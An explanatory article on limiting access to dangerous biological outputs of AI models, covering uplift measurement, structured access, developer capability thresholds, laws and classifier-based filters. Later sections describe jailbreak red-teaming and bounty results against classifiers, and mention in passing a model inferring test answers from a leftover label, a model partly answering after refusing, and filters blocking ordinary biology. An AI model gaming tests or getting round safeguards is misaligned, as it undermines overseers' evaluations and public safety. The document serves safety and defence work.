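# Controlling access to sensitive outputs of generative models

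## What counts as a sensitive output and where access can be limited

Generative models are AI systems that produce text, images, computer code, or the strings of letters that represent proteins and genomes. Most of their output is harmless. A sensitive output is one that could materially help someone cause serious harm, such as practical guidance on making a biological weapon. Developers try to keep these outputs from people who would misuse them while keeping the models available to doctors, students and researchers. They choose what a model learns, train it to refuse some requests, filter questions and answers, check who the user is, and decide whether anyone outside the organisation may hold a copy of the model.

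Biology is the main case, partly because the physical barriers are low. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) points out that a person of modest means can get the equipment for much biological work, which is not true of nuclear weapons. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, notes that biological agents may also pose larger risks than chemical ones because some can spread from person to person.

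### Dual-use knowledge and uplift

Much biological knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both beneficial and harmful ends. The most common way to make flu vaccine, for example, requires growing the influenza virus. According to the CDC's *How Influenza (Flu) Vaccines Are Made*, manufacturers inject live virus into fertilised hens' eggs, wait several days while it multiplies, and harvest the fluid. A question about growing a virus could therefore come from someone at a vaccine plant, a schoolchild or, far more rarely, someone planning harm, and all three might word it the same way.

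A correct answer given to the wrong person is an information hazard, which Bostrom (2011) defined in *Information Hazards* as a risk arising from the spread of true information. But much true and worrying information is already in libraries and on the internet, so developers also ask about uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with a model than with their other resources. An answer that any search engine would return gives little uplift, even if its subject is alarming.

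To measure uplift, researchers need a comparison group. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* compared people who had ChatGPT o1 and the internet with people who had only the internet, as both groups attempted a complex but common laboratory procedure. The uplift is the difference between the groups' results, though this pilot was too small to produce a statistically significant difference.

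Sources define "uplift" differently. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, apply the word when AI lets people do complex research faster or with less expertise. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reserves it for capabilities that a malicious person could not find anywhere else. A model that saves an expert a month of work would meet only the first definition. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label, partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support.

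Developers use such evidence to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Many have published capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which they say those safeguards must apply.

### Language models and biological design tools

Two kinds of model matter here. General language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text and answer in text. Biological design tools learn from biological data and predict or design molecules, proteins or genomes. For example, RFdiffusion generates new protein structures to meet a specification, and Evo 2 generates long stretches of DNA.

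Sandbrink, who introduced the term "biological design tools", thought these tools and language models would change the risk in different ways. Language models would mostly widen access to existing knowledge by explaining it to people without training and helping them when an experiment failed. Design tools would let already skilled groups make things that nobody could make before. In 2023, he called much of this speculative.

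The distinction is still useful, but it has become less clear. Anthropic reports that its Claude Fable 5 language model outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks, so language models no longer help only beginners. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which Claude designed protein binders (molecules that attach to a chosen target) without human direction, and laboratory tests confirmed that they worked. Language models can also operate the specialised tools. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) agents (language models set up to plan and carry out a task in many steps) that choose a biological tool, prepare its inputs and interpret its outputs.

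Language models and protein design tools still differ sharply in the safeguards that suit them. Users have to ask a language model for help in words, and developers can train the model to decline. A protein design tool takes in a structure or sequence and returns another, and nothing in that exchange expresses a purpose. Chan and colleagues conclude that these tools cannot detect intent or refuse requests, so safety depends more on controls outside the model.

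Biological outputs are also harder to screen. A reader can usually tell what a paragraph of instructions is for, but nobody can yet reliably predict from its sequence what an unfamiliar protein will do. For that reason, *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that content filters fit biology badly and that developers should check the user instead. Chan and colleagues still keep output screening as one layer among several.

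### From staged release to structured access

Developers first treated the problem as a question of what to publish. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and held back the larger versions for fear that people would use them to produce fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Meanwhile, four outside research organisations studied misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written text.

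OpenAI watched public forums during those nine months and found some talk of misuse but little skill or follow-through. It could not see what governments or well-organised criminals were doing. The lack of observed misuse also doesn't show that the delay worked, since the early fears may have been too high. The limits of withholding the model were clearer, because students working independently at two universities replicated it and one group published its version. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that, with the smaller models already public, motivated people could reproduce the larger ones.

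In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) found a deeper fault in the approach. GPT-2's smaller versions were worse at everything, not just the risky things, and anyone who downloaded one could alter it freely. He called this selective disclosure and thought it worked poorly for practical know-how. People either know too little to use the technology at all or know enough to use it as they please, so no amount of disclosure can limit them to good uses.

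Shevlane's alternative was to let people use the tool while withholding the information needed to rebuild it. He calls this structured access and defines it as a controlled interaction between a user and an AI system. It needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls prevent the user from altering or copying the system to escape the use controls.

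His early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through an API, an interface that let users query the model while it stayed on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI sorted proposed uses into those it considered generally safe, those it banned and those it would judge case by case. It could watch for violations, cut off violators and change the rules later.

One objection is that this leaves a company deciding who gets what. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that open release gives people the freedom to use a model but no say over how others use it. The point about open release is fair, but it does not help much while the company sets the rules. Hosting also protects a model only as long as the developer can keep it secret. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through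 a hosted service in 2022, and that the model leaked 12 days later.

Since then developers have added more safeguards to hosted models. Refusal training and automated monitoring of inputs and outputs were in common use by July 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025). In 2026 Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology queries. The company promised researchers trusted access, a programme that gives vetted users a model with fewer restrictions.

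Trusted access is one form of managed access, the wider practice of limiting a tool or dataset to users who meet set criteria. The life sciences used managed access well before chatbots existed. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) gives the example of GISAID, a database of influenza and other virus genomes where users register with an institutional email address and accept the terms of use.

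### The path of one request

Suppose a student asks a hosted chatbot how manufacturers grow influenza virus for vaccines. The developer could have intervened at several points, the earliest of them months before she asked.

Developers can remove documents, such as detailed accounts of weaponisation, from a model's training data. This can keep the model from learning specific dangerous details, though it may still piece some of them together from harmless material. Removing many documents also removes knowledge that vaccine researchers need.

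When a user signs in to their account, the developer can limit access by checking their location against sanctions lists, asking for proof of identity or granting only the permissions their work requires. These checks can make misuse traceable and turn away people who fail the criteria, but they cannot stop a vetted scientist who means harm or someone using a stolen identity.

**The classifier on the question.** A classifier is a smaller automated system that checks whether a question or answer falls in a restricted category. If it flags the student's question, the service may refuse her or use a fallback, which sends the request to a less capable model. Flagging her harmless question would be a false positive, and letting a restricted question through would be a false negative. The classifier can stop recognisably dangerous requests, but not a harmful project split into innocent-looking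 parts.

**The model's own refusal.** Developers teach a model to refuse requests through fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. They train it on examples of requests it should decline, or reward it for responses that human reviewers prefer. This can stop the model from answering plain requests for dangerous help, but it does not remove the dangerous information from the model, so unusual wording (a "jailbreak") can sometimes draw it out.

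A second check runs a classifier on the model's answer, either before the student sees it or as it appears. This can block a dangerous answer to a question that seemed harmless, but the classifier can miss some dangerous answers, and running it slows the reply.

After a model has responded, the developer can review an account's activity for patterns that no single message reveals, then suspend the user. This can stop a prolonged effort, but it cannot take back an answer already given. It also intrudes on privacy and may flag ordinary research. Agents give developers more to monitor because, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, warning signs may be spread across tool use, code and data access. The Forum also observes that a flat refusal may prompt a malicious user to vary their approach and become harder to spot, so a developer might sometimes prefer to monitor the user instead of refusing.

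**Release of the weights.** Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it without oversight. A developer who keeps them private can stop outsiders from removing the model's safeguards, but can't stop another developer from training and releasing a similar model. Code and training data also need guarding. Carter and Butchello point out that if these are published, a competent user with enough computing power can build an equivalent model from them.

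Releasing a model's weights undoes most of the other controls. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) list the controls that a developer has while hosting a model but loses over any copy that someone downloads: monitoring use, limiting its rate, revoking access, updating the safeguards and withdrawing the model. The table shows these lost controls alongside the Frontier Model Forum's July 2025 account of which controls developers were using for each kind of model.

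| Control | Language models | Biological design tools | After a download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Common | Increasingly common | Remains, but fine-tuning can restore some of what is missing |
| Refusal training | Common | Only theorised | Remains until someone removes it by fine-tuning |
| Classifiers and monitoring | Common | Only theorised | Lost |
| Checks on who gets access | Widely used | Widely used | Lost for every later user of the copy |

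No single control covers every route to harm, so the Frontier Model Forum recommends layering controls that fail for different reasons. Two filters that each miss one restricted request in ten will together miss about one in a hundred if their misses are unrelated, but still one in ten if they miss the same requests.

Some useful safeguards are outside the AI developer's control. A biological design is harmless until someone makes it, and many companies that make DNA to order screen their orders and customers. In July 2025 the Frontier Model Forum noted that the law did not require this screening and that some suppliers did not do it.

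## Deciding which capabilities need restricting

Developers usually decide before release whether a model needs biological safeguards. They test what it can do and compare the results with capability thresholds they set in advance. The two main dangers the thresholds cover are models that help people with little training make a known weapon and models that help skilled people make a new one.

### The current thresholds

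Anthropic calls its two thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. It has CB-2 capabilities if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the few world-leading specialists whose knowledge is now the main barrier to developing new weapons. Anthropic (2026) revised this second threshold in May 2026 to better match the threat it had in mind.

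For a model at CB-1, Anthropic runs classifiers on live conversations, controls who may be exempted from them, pays outsiders who report ways around them, and guards the weights against theft.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two capability levels, High and Critical. A High model can meaningfully help novices create known severe threats. A Critical model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering cycle without a person. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models need them even for internal use. Astra is High for biology but Critical for cybersecurity, so OpenAI had to restrict its own staff's use of it and pause internal work that did not comply.

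The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has one level for this kind of misuse. A model reaches it by giving people with low to medium resources enough help to add to expected harm on a severe scale. The company sets an alert threshold below that level so it has time to prepare. Before releasing a model that has reached the level, the company reviews a written case that the safeguards are adequate.

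These thresholds use the terms "significantly", "meaningfully" and "severe" rather than numbers, which leaves a lot to the judgement of the company that wants to release the model.

### When a developer cannot rule a threshold out

In May 2025 Anthropic put stronger safeguards on a new model, Claude Opus 4, without having established that it needed them. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force let a model keep the ordinary protections (AI Safety Level 2, or ASL-2) only if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The relevant threshold resembled today's CB-1 but also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had been able to say that earlier models fell short of it, but could no longer say so about Opus 4, so it applied the stronger ASL-3 safeguards.

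The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants fewer safeguards. This makes sense if a false alarm blocks some users' questions and a missed danger could kill many people. But "we cannot rule it out" gets easier to say with every new model, and if every new model might have crossed a threshold, the threshold no longer helps a developer distinguish between them. Anthropic now treats its recent models as having CB-1 capabilities, though it admits that it is hard to be sure. OpenAI likewise rates Astra as High as a precaution, and says that further laboratory studies might change that rating.

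A developer also has to decide what the extra safeguards should stop. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), Anthropic assumed that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. It therefore concentrated on preventing sustained help and accepted weaker protection against someone who needed only a little guidance. It also measured added harm against the tools people had in 2023. The fixed date is useful because, if testers compared each model only with the last one, many small gains could add up to a large one without any single comparison raising concern.

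OpenAI took a similar step in June 2025, when it announced stronger safeguards and more testing as its models approached the High level for biology.

### Questions, design tasks and expert judgement

The cheapest evidence to collect comes from question benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. The best known is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, built with the Center for AI Safety. It has 322 questions about practical virology, many about experiments that have gone wrong. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0% and beat every expert who had taken the test.

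The experts' average score understates how much they know. Each question lists several statements, and an answer earns credit only if it selects all the true ones and none of the false ones. A virologist who judges four statements correctly and one incorrectly gets no credit for that question.

OpenAI gave Astra this test and three others aimed at the High threshold. It compared Astra's scores with baselines drawn from experts' results, usually the score needed to place in the top fifth.

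| What the test covers | Expert mark | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experiments that went wrong | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in well-known published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Know-how that people usually pick up in a laboratory | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column adjusts for refusals, because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. Astra passed the know-how test only because of this adjustment. OpenAI therefore counts three passes out of four, but thinks two of those three tests may have become too easy to be informative.

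For the higher thresholds, developers set tasks that use unpublished laboratory data, so that the answers cannot have been in a model's training data. Anthropic and OpenAI both use data from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, on whether altered versions of a harmless virus's shell will assemble properly. Anthropic considers a result notable if the model, using reasoning alone, beats a simple application of an existing protein model, as Mythos 5.1 did. OpenAI's threshold is much higher. In its version, where models also receive thousands of worked examples, the existing protein model scored 0.288, Astra scored 0.528 and the provisional threshold was 0.600. Astra therefore failed OpenAI's test despite scoring well above the kind of baseline that Anthropic uses. Astra also fell short on OpenAI's three other current tests for the Critical level, but OpenAI calls those thresholds preliminary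 too.

Developers also use red-teaming, in which experts try to misuse a model. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic generally gave the experts a "helpful-only" version, without the usual safeguards, and asked them to rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (the rare insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Nobody has yet given an Anthropic model a 4.

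The reviewers also found calculations that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while the others kept them in their later work.

A tabletop exercise, in which people plan a project without carrying it out, gave a more worrying result. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group paired five PhD-level biologists, two of them specialists in plant disease, with people skilled at using language models and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best non-specialist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model. Because every team had the model,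 their opinions are the only evidence of how much it helped.

### Controlled trials

Three controlled trials published in 2026 measured uplift directly, each against a group that had only the internet.

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested 153 novices in a real laboratory on several tasks that together resembled a viral genetics workflow. They estimated that people with language models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the result was not statistically significant (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). People with the models did tend to get further through the tasks, most clearly in growing cells.

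In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) also studied novices, but on eight sets of tasks that needed no laboratory. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They beat the experts on three of the four sets with expert scores, but the assisted novices still did worse than the models alone.

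In its own trial, reported in the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had 33 biologists with PhD-level training write plans and protocols for virology and for catastrophic scenarios. On a scale from 0 to 1, those with a model scored 0.64 and those with only the internet scored 0.37, a significant difference. The graders did not consider any of the plans fully workable.

The novices showed a fourfold gain on written tasks but no clear gain in the laboratory, possibly because the model can do most of a written task itself. A novice who copies out a correct answer gets full marks without understanding it. In a laboratory, the novice has to handle the equipment, notice that something looks wrong and describe the problem well enough to get useful advice. Some participants in the laboratory trial also lost time to incorrect answers from the models, which an experienced scientist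 might have spotted.

Laboratory work also involves a series of steps, which makes a real benefit hard to detect. Suppose a procedure has five steps and a novice has a 50% chance of getting through each. About 3 novices in 100 will finish. If a model raises each chance to 60%, about 8 in 100 will. That more than doubles the success rate, but in a trial with about 75 people in each group, the expected number of finishers would be only about two without the model and six with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

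The laboratory result is better described as uncertain than as negative, because its interval ranges from the model making novices a quarter less successful to making them more than twice as successful.

It is also getting old. Hong and colleagues' trial tested models from mid-2025, and the smaller laboratory pilot described earlier used the older ChatGPT o1. The best score on the Virology Capabilities Test rose from o3's 43.8% in 2025 to Astra's 57.8% in September 2026. Results on written tasks may have changed too. In 2024, OpenAI gave GPT-4 to some of a group of 50 PhD-level experts and 50 students and found no significant improvement in their answers about creating biological threats. Anthropic's positive result came two years later with stronger models, although the tasks were different.

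No published laboratory trial appears to have measured how much a language model helps experienced biologists with this kind of work. This gap is serious because experts are better able than novices to notice a model's mistakes and use the rest of its advice.

### Findings for the newest models

By mid-2026 Anthropic was restricting biology more tightly than its own thresholds required. The company releases its most capable model in two forms: Fable for everyone, and Mythos for vetted users, with looser safeguards. When it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged the model to be below the CB-2 threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could give significant uplift to well-resourced attackers. In August Anthropic repeated that Fable 5 could provide significant uplift to a malicious actor, and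 cited a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological or chemical weapons programmes.

These statements are compatible, because a model can help a capable team a great deal without replacing its most valuable scientist. They also show that Anthropic was worried about the model even though it did not treat it as having CB-2 capabilities. Anthropic blocked requests for dual-use research biology. It had not done this with weaker models such as Opus 5, which it also treats as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

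Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September. The model matched the best human participants at predicting and designing RNA sequences from a small set of measurements, a task that Dyno Therapeutics had given to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Anthropic weighed this result against the model's poor strategic judgement, shortage of new ideas and tendency to misreport published findings, and kept the same safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes the same split, with strong biology safeguards on Fable and access to Mythos by application.

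SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's classifiers switched off. OpenAI reports that Astra got the highest scores SecureBio had seen on the Virology Capabilities Test and on a second version of it. Astra scored about the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test about especially dangerous human pathogens. It scored lower than Sol, 61.6% to 67.6%, on questions that only a handful of experts in the world could answer.

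The larger gains came when Astra worked as an agent. A helpful-only version tried to rebuild biological AI models from the papers describing them and reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also the first model SecureBio had tested that could produce plausible protein designs within set limits on time and computing power. In a test of evading DNA-order screening, Astra gave the first answer to earn full marks, though SecureBio's experts doubted the answer would be practical.

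Outside testers learn more about what a model can do when the developer gives them a version that doesn't refuse. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers both the version OpenAI meant to launch and one without its safeguards. SecureBio had only about a week to test GPT-5.5 and no version without safeguards. The model refused so many of the protein design tasks that the testers could conclude little about its ability. They did find that it sometimes declined a task and then supplied part of the answer as a safer "alternative". SecureBio also has a benchmark, BioTIER, that tests whether a model refuses the right requests.

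### Do the tests show real-world risk?

Researchers disagree about how useful these results are for judging the chance of an attack. People who take the scores seriously can point to laboratory results. According to the summary of *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk from SecureBio, the team tried AI-written protocols in a real laboratory and confirmed that the models' abilities carried over. That answers the objection that models merely write convincing nonsense, but it does not show that a beginner could follow the same protocol.

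Sceptics can point to flaws in the tests. Anthropic plans to drop its test of evading DNA screening because the automatic grader may pass designs that would not work biologically and fail some that might. OpenAI retired a protein test partly because some versions of its model had inferred how many answers were correct from a label left in the test's software. The grader's errors could raise or lower scores, while the leftover label would make a model look more capable than it is.

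Anthropic relies more on human judgement for its CB-2 decision, which avoids some of these problems but creates others. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, points out that the decision depends heavily on labour-intensive tests. These tests are slow to repeat for every new model, and the panels are small. When one of three chemists finds a model useless and the other two compare it to a specialist, the conclusion may depend on which chemists were available.

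Evaluators have started to change their methods in response. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, say that a central aim of their team's work in 2025 was to move from asking whether a model knows biology to asking whether it meaningfully expands harmful capabilities. Even a perfect answer would not establish whether anyone with the means wants to carry out an attack, or whether they could get the materials unnoticed. Steph Guerra, who led a RAND report on the subject, told Owens (2026), in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", but still wanted several layers of protection.

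As sceptics point out, nobody has shown a novice making a weapon with a chatbot's help, and the laboratory trials give some reason to think it would be difficult. Skilled people are a stronger reason to restrict the newest models, because they gained significantly in Anthropic's written trial and can correct many of the mistakes that mislead beginners. Thresholds based on novices may therefore measure the risk from the less dangerous group.

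### What the law requires

These frameworks began as voluntary promises, and Anthropic (2026) still describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Two sets of rules now make parts of these frameworks legally binding. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

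Such a company must publish and follow a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon and so contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in damage. By the time it releases a new frontier model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators were involved. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

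SB 53 lets each developer set its own threshold for how capable a model must be before the developer restricts it. A developer breaks the law if it fails to publish the threshold, ignores it or misleads the public about it.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public. The safety and security chapter of its general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act's duties also apply to companies that don't sign. Signatories must examine chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in every case, define levels of risk in advance and decide which they will accept. They must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, and may not proceed with a model if they judge its risks unacceptable.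 The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce the Act's duties with fines.

Under the code, but not under SB 53, a company's finding that a risk is unacceptable can stop a release. The company makes that finding itself, although the AI Office can question it. By September 2026, Anthropic had written CB-1 and corresponding tiers for its other thresholds into a separate compliance framework covering both the California law and the European code. It can still revise those thresholds, but SB 53 requires it to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

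## Filtering questions and answers with classifiers

Once a developer decides that a model needs biological safeguards, it relies heavily on classifiers to apply them day to day. The classifiers check the conversations of everyone who uses the service, including people who will never ask about biology, so they must be accurate and use little compute. Anthropic and OpenAI have both described their systems in outline, withholding details that could help an attacker.

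### From written rules to a working filter

Anthropic begins with a list of rules in plain English, called a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) gives a simplified example about chemical weapons. Its rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medicines, but not help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The researchers found that specifying allowed content was essential for limiting needless refusals, presumably because a classifier trained only on dangerous examples might flag anything that mentioned a chemical.

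To create training examples, Anthropic then has a helpful-only model write and answer questions, both allowed and forbidden by the rules. The researchers also reword the examples and add attacks that a model invents from descriptions of known ones. They mix in harmless questions and answers from contractors, again to reduce false positives. They use all these examples, each labeled harmful or harmless, to fine-tune a language model that only classifies.

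This makes the filter fairly easy to change. If Anthropic starts to worry about a new kind of weapon, or finds that the filter is blocking too much, its staff can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifier, as they did for Fable 5 in the summer of 2026.

The first version used two classifiers, one for the user's question and another that scored the model's answer token by token as it appeared (a token is a word or part of a word). Users expect to see text straight away, and a check on the complete answer, though simpler, could not take back what was already on the screen. During training, the second classifier gets the beginning of a text and learns to predict whether the whole text is harmful. In use, it updates its prediction with every token, and the service cuts the answer off if the score passes a set threshold.

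A flag can lead to a refusal, a fallback to another model (from Fable 5 to Opus 5, for example) or a review of the account. Anthropic runs slower, more powerful classifiers over conversations afterwards, when nobody is waiting for a reply.

A flag is weak evidence that the person who triggered it intends harm. Suppose a filter flags 5 exchanges in every 10,000, and 1 exchange in 100,000 is a real attempt to get help with a weapon. A million exchanges would produce 500 flags but only 10 real attempts, so at least 98% of the flags would be false alarms. A fallback would only slightly inconvenience the people flagged by mistake, whereas an automatic ban could seriously harm them.

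### Why developers add a filter to a model that already refuses

Trained refusals are easy to get around. In May 2025 Anthropic wrote that many widely known jailbreaks worked against most of the AI models then available, unless classifiers protected them. Anthropic worried most about universal jailbreaks, which work on the large majority of questions in a field and so in effect give the user a model without safeguards.

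Sharma and colleagues tested Claude with and without the classifiers on jailbreaks that they had kept out of the training data. Claude refused 14% of these jailbreaks without the classifiers and more than 95% with them.

A smaller classifier can filter questions and answers better than the main model because it has only one task. The main model has to be useful on every subject and follow many unusual instructions, and training it to be more cautious could make it worse at both. A developer can also switch off the classifier for a vetted researcher without changing the main model.

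Classifiers also have the advantage that they can be fixed quickly. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from its earlier tests and split them into an older half and a newer half. It had a language model write variations on the older attacks and trained a classifier on them. The success rate of the newer attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took an hour or two, though Anthropic warned that deploying one could take days.

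The repair also raised the false positive rate on the biology part of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 17.9% to 21.5%. A filter that interrupts very few of a service's users overall can still interrupt its biologists often.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. Participants had to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers' central estimate is that participants spent about 4,700 hours on the task, and their cautious estimate is more than 3,000.

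A jailbreak counted as universal if it drew answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. No participant found one. One reported jailbreak seemed to succeed, but the researchers traced the result to a fault in the software around the classifier. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no participant got answers to more than six questions.

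The prototype refused far too much to be used in a public product. Sharma and colleagues then built a second version from smaller models, with new rules about chemical weapons. That version refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. Both figures are for the second version, but the 3,000 hours of attacks were on the first, so the study did not show that one filter could resist attacks that well while adding so few refusals and so little computing.

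The classifiers did less well in a public challenge soon afterward. Anthropic invited anyone to try to get eight answers about chemical weapons past a set of classifiers. 339 people succeeded on the first question, but only four got through all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50.

The answers they got scored lower than an unguarded model's on seven of the eight questions. The contest rules may explain some of that gap, because people moved on as soon as they had a passing answer and had no reason to improve it.

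How reassuring this result is depends on the attacker. Anthropic was mainly concerned with a non-expert who needed dozens of answers. With the filter, getting those answers took about a week of work by a skilled jailbreaker, instead of a quick search for a known jailbreak. But a trained scientist stuck on one step may need only one answer, and 339 people got one. A test that counts only universal jailbreaks therefore leaves out part of the risk.

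Anthropic used different classifiers when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Before the release, it checked how often they blocked either a question or the model's answer to it:

| Test material | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own trial of planning a biological attack | 100% |
| About 10,000 versions of 25 harmful biology questions, altered with known jailbreak methods | 99.7% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 72.3% |
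| WMDP, a public set of questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge | 64.6% |

The two lower figures come from tests that leave out the most hazardous material, so Anthropic did not expect to block everything in them. The 99.7% figure covers only methods that Anthropic already knew about, so it is less impressive than it looks.

Anthropic planned for the filter to fail sometimes. It paid outside firms to search public forums and black markets for universal jailbreaks, and offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for reports of them. It expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on at most 10% to 20% of days.

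### What changed in 2026

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a successor that costs much less to run. They made three changes and tested the filter again after each.

The first change replaced the separate checks with one classifier that scores the answer together with the question, because some answers look harmless on their own but are plainly harmful when read with the question. This worked better but took 50% more compute.

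Next, they split the work into two stages. A classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a better classifier that uses more. The first classifier can be very sensitive because its false alarms lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

Finally, they replaced the low-compute classifier with a linear probe, which takes even less compute. As a language model generates text, it computes long lists of internal numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The probe estimates the probability of harm as σ(w·a + b), where a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant and σ is a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1.

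The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

Training a probe to work on unfinished answers takes care because the training data has only one label for each complete exchange. If two answers open with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to say something dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe to rate the shared paragraph as 50% likely to be harmful. To avoid this, the researchers gave most weight to the places where the probe assigned the highest probability of harm. They also averaged the score over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word could not cause an entire answer to be rated harmful.

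For exchanges that reach the second stage, the system combines the probe's score, weighted at 55%, with the separate classifier's, weighted at 45%. The pair outperformed either one alone. The mistakes of a probe and a separate classifier also tended to overlap less than those of two separate classifiers. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions.

The table shows the results for each version. A bypass counted as "serious" if it got more than five of eight answers with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and as "universal" if it got all eight.

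| Version | Attempts by testers | Serious bypasses | Universal bypasses | Computing cost, compared with the first row | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on question and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One check on both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | None in the reward programme, but outside experts found some | 27.8% | 0.036% |
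| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | None | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the last version, and the one serious bypass took 30 hours to find. Anthropic also ran this version in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of that traffic to the second stage, which would have refused roughly one in 110 of the exchanges it received.

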